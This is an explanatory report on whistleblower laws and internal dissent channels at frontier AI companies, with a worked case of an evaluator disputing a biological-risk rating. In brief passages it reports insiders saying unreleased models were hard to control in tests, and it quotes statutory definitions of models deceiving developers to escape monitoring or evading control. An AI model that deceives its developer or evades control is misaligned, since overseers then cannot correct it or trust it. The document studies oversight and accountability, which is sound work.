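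In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that several researchers had left AI companies with public warnings in recent years, but that most of the criticism had been directed at OpenAI.

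Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Like Kokotajlo, he was willing to give up money, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating the danger to make his company seem more powerful and valuable, as some people suspect AI employees of doing. This is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

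Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned. He was speaking for himself and cited no survey, but he was better placed than most to know.

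Hubinger could believe his estimate and still accept Anthropic's official position, which that month rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic was rating particular models, while Hubinger was talking about AI in general over ten years, including other companies' models and more powerful models that nobody had built yet. To find out whether he disagreed with the official rating, somebody would have to ask him about the same models, harm and period.

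Senior people said similar things that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical of such warnings. He accused technology companies of calling for restraint while their lobbyists worked against it, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Even a sincere warning from a company's leaders may therefore not predict what the company will do.

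### The November 2026 report of unnamed insiders

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the most direct report of disagreement over particular models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

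OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It added that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. As Mills reported them, neither reply disputed that many employees held these views.

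The companies had not yet released the models, so an objection could still change the decision, as an NRC non-concurrence can. But readers of the Axios report can't tell whether anyone had written the objections down, what evidence the objectors cited or who answered them. "Many" is also hard to interpret. Even if every source were an employee, 25 people would be less than 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July. The sources may well have known what hundreds of colleagues thought, or they may have talked mostly to people who agreed with them.

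### Estimating what staff as a whole believe

Testimony is most convincing when other people can check it. Vox had the documents showing OpenAI's exit agreements, and OpenAI confirmed what they said, so one person with good evidence was enough and outsiders did not need to know how many employees objected. A claim that "many" employees distrust a risk rating is harder to check, because letters, resignations and interviews all come from people who chose to speak, and they may not represent the staff as a whole.

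The July 2026 signature count does not show how many employees agreed with the letter. About 4% of employees at the three companies had signed by the first evening. The figure would be 4% if half the staff agreed and 8% of those signed, or if only a tenth agreed and 40% of those signed.

People may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to what they believe. When OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, from his ban on criticizing the company, he said nothing at first because he thought he still couldn't reveal that the ban had existed. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thought such bans mattered less than confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's work and reputations, and researchers' wish to seem like neutral experts. Employees who think the official rating is about right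 also have little reason to write an open letter or call a reporter, so public testimony could make staff seem more worried than they are.

Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking everyone the same question, but their results depend on the wording. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but gave 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the more specific question should have received the lower probability.

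A company could get a better answer from an anonymous survey asking everyone who had read a draft risk report whether they would rate the risk higher, lower or the same. If 70% responded, as in the NRC's 2015 staff survey, and 30% of those said higher, then between 21% and 51% of all readers would favour a higher rating, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

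## Laws that protect dissent inside AI companies

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee soon quoted the right-to-warn letter in its analysis of SB 1047, an early AI safety bill. A later California law, SB 53, has protected some AI company staff who report dangers since January 2026. Illinois will have similar rules from January 2027, and the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. These laws deal with dangers and violations, and none deals directly with disagreement over a risk estimate. Whether a dissenter is protected therefore depends on each law's exact wording.

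### Who can report under California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

The new protection for reporting dangers applies only to a "covered employee", which the statute defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks.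 The definition leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things: that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

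- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect anyone who goes to the press. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

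Other employees can rely on an older California law, which protects anyone who reports a violation of law to the government or a manager. SB 53 expanded what they can report by making it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own published safety framework. Staff could now report to the Attorney General the kind of broken testing promise that Jacob Hilton had worried about at OpenAI.

### The internal process and the remedies

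A large developer must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

This gives directors information that managers might prefer to keep from them. But the company doesn't have to appoint expert reviewers, explain its reasoning or hear an appeal. A monthly message saying that it had looked into the matter and taken no action would apparently be enough. LawAI adds that the statute doesn't define "reasonable" or forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Identifying the reporter is easier if only a few people may use the process.

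Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover their legal fees. They must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, but it need not have been the only reason, as in nuclear whistleblower law. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. The order stays in force during an appeal.

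The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

### An evaluator who thinks the rating is ten times too low

Suppose Eve is an evaluator at AICorp who thinks the company's biological weapons tests stopped too soon. AICorp publicly rates the risk as "very low", by which its analysts mean 1 in 10,000 a year, but Eve thinks it is 1 in 1,000. She believes her colleagues were honest and followed the company's framework.

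Assessing this kind of risk is Eve's job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. If she did the same work for an outside testing firm, SB 53 would not protect her.

She then has to show reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. A biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, so the harm is large enough, but the statute sets no minimum probability. A court might well consider a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of mass death substantial, since society would not accept that risk from a nuclear plant. If AICorp's estimate were 1 in 10 million and Eve's were 1 in a million, they would disagree just as much, but her case would be much weaker. Her protection depends on how dangerous she reasonably thinks the model is, not on how far she disagrees with AICorp. An employee who fully accepted an alarming official estimate could have a better claim than Eve.

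The word "specific" may cause Eve more trouble. She has found a weakness in the evidence that the model is safe, and AICorp could argue that this isn't evidence of a specific danger. Her case would be stronger if she had repeated the tests and the model had given her usable instructions.

Eve could instead argue that the published rating breaks the law. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", and an estimate that is ten times too low might qualify. However, the ban does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Eve thinks her colleagues were honest, so she would have to argue that their estimate was unreasonable. That would be easier if she had sent her managers a written objection before publication and they had ignored it.

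If both arguments fail, she can still use the anonymous process, which requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. But as LawAI points out, the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. If AICorp discovered who she was and punished her for a sincere report, she might have no claim under SB 53.

Eve therefore has a plausible but uncertain case for protection, and she might not know whether she is protected until a court decides. The wording also gives her an incentive to misrepresent her concern, because she gets the least protection for saying what she believes, that honest colleagues made a mistake, and more for accusing them of misleading the public or overstating the danger. Even a protected report might not lead anyone to recheck the estimate, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law.

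### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has no section on whistleblowers and does not require an internal reporting process. An early version had a whistleblower section that protected employees and contractors. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), lawmakers removed this section, and the sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that state labour law already covered most or all of it.

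Bores had a good point, because Section 740 of the state's labour law, on the New York State Senate's website, protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The employees don't have to work on safety, and the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. Eve would benefit less than someone worried about smaller harms, because she would still have to argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance was substantial and that her concern was specific. The RAISE Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could also report one as a violation.

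The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's whistleblower rules almost word for word. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. But it leaves out California's provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and court orders, and it creates no right to sue. The annual outside audits that begin in 2028 must check whether a company follows the rules on safety frameworks and risk statements, but need not check whether its anonymous reporting process works.

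Illinois's general Whistleblower Act covers employees in any job who tell a supervisor, a board member or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger. It requires only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, so it could protect an honest but poorly supported warning that California law is less likely to protect.

SB 315 also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose violations of the new AI law. The sentence doesn't specify a recipient, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper. Another part of the law looks like a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports made under section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

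### The European Union

The European AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, runs an online reporting tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to such a provider can use the tool, so contractors and outside evaluators should qualify. Users can stay anonymous, write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

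eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether the matter is in its remit. It reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Until 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. It now does.

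The tool is for reporting violations of the AI Act, so Eve would have to present her disagreement as a violation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons. Eve could argue that AICorp had not properly addressed a risk that it underestimated tenfold, but AICorp would reply that the Act doesn't forbid an honest error. The AI Office can at least call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who may judge the testing better than a state attorney general's staff could.

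### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Policy Soup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no committee activity since. The bill is not yet law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

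The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current staff, former employees and contractors, and would protect reports to members of Congress. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill provides for reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

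The important phrase for Eve is "failure to appropriately respond". The bill protects reports of a substantial and specific danger only if the employee reasonably believes that someone has failed to respond to it properly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should delete the phrase, because employees would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to even a superficial response.

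That criticism is convincing for obvious dangers, but in a dispute over an estimate, the phrase might give companies some incentive to create a real dissent channel. AICorp could more easily show that it had responded appropriately if it had asked independent experts to review Eve's objection and had answered it with reasons. Eve would still be taking a big risk, because no court has decided what "appropriately" means here.

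Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out staff of independent testing organisations and covers only violations of federal law. A report that AICorp had broken California's ban on misleading statements would not be protected on that basis alone.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), a separate House draft from June 2026, has its own section against retaliation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave Californian staff with less protection than they have now. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 adds voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but no enforceable rights for staff.

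| Law | Status in December 2026 | Dangers staff can report if nobody broke a rule | Anonymous route |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks, for covered employees only | Internal process at large developers |
| New York RAISE Act and labour law | RAISE Act starts 1 January 2027; labour law in force | Any substantial and specific danger to the public | None in the RAISE Act |
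| Illinois SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | SB 315 starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risks under SB 315; any substantial and specific danger under the Whistleblower Act | Internal process at large developers |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protection in force since 2 August 2026 | None, because reports must concern a violation | The AI Office's tool |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Substantial and specific dangers that have not received an appropriate response | None in the bill |

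### How far protection should go

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that AI experts who warn of danger should be protected because the models are complex and opaque and governments do little to oversee their development. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act also grew out of his concern about non-disclosure agreements, which he had raised with OpenAI, and 22 groups have backed the bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

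Critics of SB 53 mostly want it to cover more people and more kinds of danger. LawAI worries that the threshold of more than 50 victims will deter employees from reporting, because nobody can calculate the exact harm from a new kind of risk. The threshold would also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents. The law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer a simple good-faith standard, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them through interpretation, for example by announcing that "covered employee" includes anyone whose work bears on safety.

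Arguments for keeping protection narrow include the risk that a report may contain trade secrets or information that would help an attacker or a hostile government, such as the prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon. California's legislators responded to both dangers by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and telling officials to "strongly consider" such risks before sharing a report with other agencies. But LawAI notes that the law does not require the Attorney General's reporting channel to be anonymous or confidential.

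The third problem is weak claims. Employees who expect a bad performance review could file a report first, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to justify dismissing them. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. Wider protection would also produce more reports from people who know less about the risks, and state officials may lack the expertise to sort them. LawAI says one advantage of SB 53's narrow scope is that the people it covers are probably the best informed.

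The arguments about secrecy mainly concern who receives a report. If a contractor warns a manager at AICorp that a test was badly designed, no secret leaves the company, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave that contractor unprotected. It is a better reason to be cautious about public disclosure, which nobody can undo. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other routes had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Their proposal, like the right-to-warn letter, leaves open who decides whether an internal review has failed.

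A good-faith standard for internal reports would place little burden on companies and would close the gap in SB 53 that could leave Eve unprotected. Some employees would abuse the standard, but the law already lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct.

### Use of the laws so far

California has not yet published figures on how often staff have used SB 53. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce annual anonymized, aggregated summaries of employees' reports. These summaries will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so they will leave out concerns that employees raised only inside their companies or with federal authorities. A low number of reports would be as hard to interpret as a low number of dissents at the NRC.

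## Reporting channels at frontier AI companies

SB 53 requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process but leaves most of the design to them. Only two of nine leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no published policy of any kind at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

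### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. In December 2025, the company published a separate policy for reporting breaches of those rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because other internal policies, which are not public, deal with lawbreaking and other misconduct.

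Anthropic wrote the December text for its employees and board members, though research partners and outside testers seem able to use it too. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, a third-party reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, but reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves another. If an evaluator thinks the company applied its rules badly but doesn't accuse the Responsible Scaling Officer of anything, the report would go to someone who may have approved the decision. The president is also a senior manager. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that staff could also report to a board member or board committee, but the institute still gave the company 0 out of 10 for a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

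On 24 March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised version, which its staff had been using since February. It added more reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations. The informal option may be the most useful change for someone with a technical doubt, because an evaluator can ask whether a test met the required standard without accusing a colleague.

The revision also aligned the reporting policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since changed that policy four times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Each change can alter what counts as a breach. In May, for example, the company revised its threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons. An employee who thinks the new threshold is too high has a serious technical objection but cannot report it as a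 breach, because Anthropic is free to amend its own policy.

### OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is dated 12 January 2026 and is 13 pages long, up from three in the version the company published in October 2024. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, from "AI safety concerns".

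An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, new risks from a model's growing capabilities, and gaps in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Eve, the evaluator, thinks her company stopped its biological weapons tests too soon, and that concern would easily qualify. OpenAI's ban on retaliation would cover her if she reasonably believed the concern needed more attention, which is easier to show than the danger SB 53 requires.

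OpenAI wants staff to try ordinary discussion first. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, and Compliance manages it. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance can still send the reporter questions through the line, which solves a problem the NRC cited with anonymous dissents.

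Misconduct and safety concerns then go through different procedures:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a goal | No deadline |
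| Update | Normally within 30 days | No deadline, but Compliance says when the review is over |
| Where it can go next | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |

Which question reviewers ask about a safety concern matters most in Eve's case. Suppose Compliance finds that the head of safety knew how short the tests were, had read Eve's objection and decided to release the model anyway. Compliance could then close the case without anyone judging whether the tests were long enough, because the right person had made the decision with the relevant information.

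OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, after real debate and with sound reasoning. If so, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most office disputes, but Eve's complaint is that the reasoning was unsound, and she can't settle that by thinking it over on her own.

OpenAI staff can report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's Attorney General, without telling the company. OpenAI says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets outside these protected disclosures. Its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, but according to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger.

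OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but an employee and a manager may disagree about whether a bad review was honest. Lower performance ratings were among the harms that NRC dissenters reported most often.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's Code of Conduct lists where employees and contractors can raise concerns and bans retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said that its internal policies cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a rule. It also said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. Employees can go to the board or to outsiders if Google misses these deadlines. No other company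 described a timetable this complete, but outsiders can't check the timetable against the internal policies.

Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to its staff but not to the public. By late 2025, neither Meta nor Google had publicly explained why it kept its policy private, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In 2026 Meta said it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, wording close to that of SB 53. Those reports would ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If either official had approved a disputed rating, they would also receive the complaint about it.

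xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published no policy either. In 2025 it told the institute that its internal policy covers only violations of laws and regulations, sets no deadlines and lists no specific forms of forbidden retaliation. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy did not specify any technical measures to protect their identity. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

The institute did not grade Microsoft, but named it with Volkswagen and Siemens as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing systems. It said this openness includes publishing annual statistics on reports, which none of the AI companies it graded does. Such openness doesn't guarantee that a warning will succeed. Shane Jones raised concerns that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could make violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft never took the product off the market, though it later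 updated some safety features, according to AIWI.

### Comparison with the nuclear program

The table compares the NRC's differing professional opinion (DPO) program with what four AI companies have published or told the Future of Life Institute. "None found" means neither the company's public statements nor the institute's assessment describes one.

| | NRC's DPO program | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
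|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Almost all employees, and contractors | Employees, and apparently research partners | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and contractors | All Meta personnel |
| Technical disagreement | Yes | Only breaches in the published policy; wider safety concerns elsewhere | Yes, as an AI safety concern | Yes, as a safety concern | Yes, as a safety concern |
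| Independent panel | Yes, normally three staff members | None found | None; Compliance consults experts | None found | None found |
| Reasoned answer | Yes, in writing | None found | Notice that the review is over | An outcome, by its own account | None found |
| Deadline | 11 to 21 business days, as a goal | None found | None for safety concerns | 90 days, by its own account | None found |
| Appeal | Yes | None found | None | Partial, by the institute's rating | None found |
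| Published record | If the employee asks and the agency agrees | None found | None | None found | None found |
| Anonymity | Confidential only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprisal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The companies do better than the NRC on anonymity and about as well on who can report, but their procedures for handling reports are weaker. SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors fill only some of those gaps.

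A blank in the table may also mean that a company has a practice it has not made public. Anthropic says its whistleblowing staff include AI experts, who could examine a technical dispute thoroughly even if no public rule requires them to. But an employee deciding whether to speak up would need to know in advance that they would do so.

### Violations and disputed judgments

Most of the leading companies accept safety concerns from employees who are not reporting a violation. OpenAI accepts concerns that don't accuse anyone, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have told the Future of Life Institute that their policies cover credible safety concerns even when no specific rule may have been broken. One criticism of these channels is that companies built them to catch violations and left no place for an employee who thinks an honest estimate is wrong. This criticism fits xAI's answers and the scope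 of Anthropic's published policy.

Staff can raise a technical dispute even through a channel for reporting breaches, if the rules are technical. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. This is very close to Eve's complaint, so she could probably have reported it as noncompliance. Anthropic also judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. If Eve disputed only that judgment, she would have more trouble naming a broken rule.

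It is harder to say whether Anthropic followed its own rules in a February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6. The rules required a detailed case on misalignment risk once a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research ability. The company determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An employee who thought the model had crossed the threshold could call the decision a breach, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could reply that the company had made the judgment the rules required.

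The classification mattered less in practice here because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. In another case, the classification could determine whether the company investigates an employee's concern or only discusses it with them.

The criticism is therefore more accurate about what happens after someone files a report. An investigator examining a possible violation has to reach a finding, but OpenAI's reviewers can close a case about safety by confirming that the proper officials considered the concern. None of the companies publicly promises that people who did not make the disputed estimate will check it and explain in writing whether the objection was right.

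### The case for informal debate

Defenders of the companies can argue that staff settle disputed judgments by talking, and that a formal review would be slower and worse. OpenAI makes part of this case, saying that safety concerns are often best handled in research, launch and policy discussions because resolving them takes a lot of context. A Compliance officer who has never tested a model may add little to a disagreement between two experienced testers.

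Conversation is also faster than a formal review, and an evaluator does more good by persuading the launch team before release than by winning a panel's agreement six months later. Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by early June its flagship was Opus 4.7. A dispute about Opus 4.6 that took 135 business days, the NRC's old goal, could have continued after the newer model replaced it as the flagship.

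Employees at AI companies may also have better access to the people in charge. Amanda Askell, for example, has described colleagues inviting her to launch meetings to hear her objections. At OpenAI, Compliance can take a concern to a board committee, whereas at the NRC an office head normally decides a DPO.

These reasons support starting with a conversation, as the NRC also requires, but they are weaker reasons to leave out a formal review, which is for disputes that conversation has failed to settle. A review also need not take half a year if the NRC can meet its new goals in difficult cases.

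Access to senior leaders also varies between employees. Anthropic and OpenAI each have thousands of staff, most of whom can't know those leaders well. A respected researcher may get an hour with the chief executive, while a contractor who found the same flaw gets only a reply from a manager. If the researcher loses the argument in a meeting, there may be no record of the objection to check when the model later misbehaves.

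### Outside ratings

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares OpenAI's January policy with 13 recommendations from AIWI's review of the 2024 version. AIWI based the recommendations on the EU's whistleblower directive and on principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Specialists in whistleblowing and employment law contributed to the review.

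OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI can't take credit for all of these changes, because OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received the recommendations. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, but found no appeal process, no performance measures and no clear evidence that Compliance was independent of executives. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

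AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though it noted that OpenAI may do these things anyway. It found only an initial update within 30 days and a follow-up after the case closes. OpenAI promises the 30-day update only for reports of misconduct, so an employee who reports a catastrophic risk as an AI safety concern has less assurance of an update than AIWI's assessment implies.

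The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies on 29 features of a good policy, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its staff scored each feature from 0 to 10, based on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 if they had no information.

| Group of features | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
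| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

The order of the top three companies means little because it depends on questionable scores. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line offers this. Full marks would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for reporting back within three months, although it had told the institute that it did both. Full marks for both would raise Google's overall score to about 6.3 and put it first. The institute was more generous to OpenAI on deadlines, giving it full marks even though its deadlines apply only to misconduct.

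The low scores for oversight are more reliable because they fit what AIWI found at OpenAI. Meta scored above zero only because it trains its staff. No company got any points for measuring how well its system works, although Anthropic has committed to monitor compliance with its reporting policy. AIWI welcomed the commitment as a first for a frontier AI company, but did not know what Anthropic would measure.

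The two groups' assessments are not fully independent. The institute credits AIWI with supporting its research on these policies, and AIWI used the institute's data in its review of OpenAI.

#### Policies and track records

A panel of seven outside experts also graded the companies on governance and accountability, which covered company structure and treatment of dissenters as well as written policies. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

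The reviewers thought Meta's behaviour was much worse than its policy. Meta has used a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute also listed OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason. The timing doesn't show whether the dismissal was retaliation, though it could raise suspicion.

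A senior Google sales employee in Britain claimed that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. A DeepMind engineer has claimed that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, a claim Google disputes.

AIWI looked at six publicly named AI whistleblowers. All six had tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. These cases may overstate how often complaints lead to change, because people whose complaints led nowhere are less likely to become known. Timnit Gebru's case contributed to Google setting up a responsible AI unit, according to AIWI, but Google had already pushed her out.

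#### Is it safer to report outside?

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. Its commentary on Anthropic cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 95% of people in documented retaliation cases had first reported internally. That figure is not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation, and most whistleblowers report internally first anyway, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021.

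The two percentages describe different groups of people, so they allow only a rough comparison. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator: (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3. Part of any real difference arises because managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about. The same reasoning supports anonymous channels inside the company, provided managers can't easily work out who wrote a report.

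### Whether staff know and trust the channels

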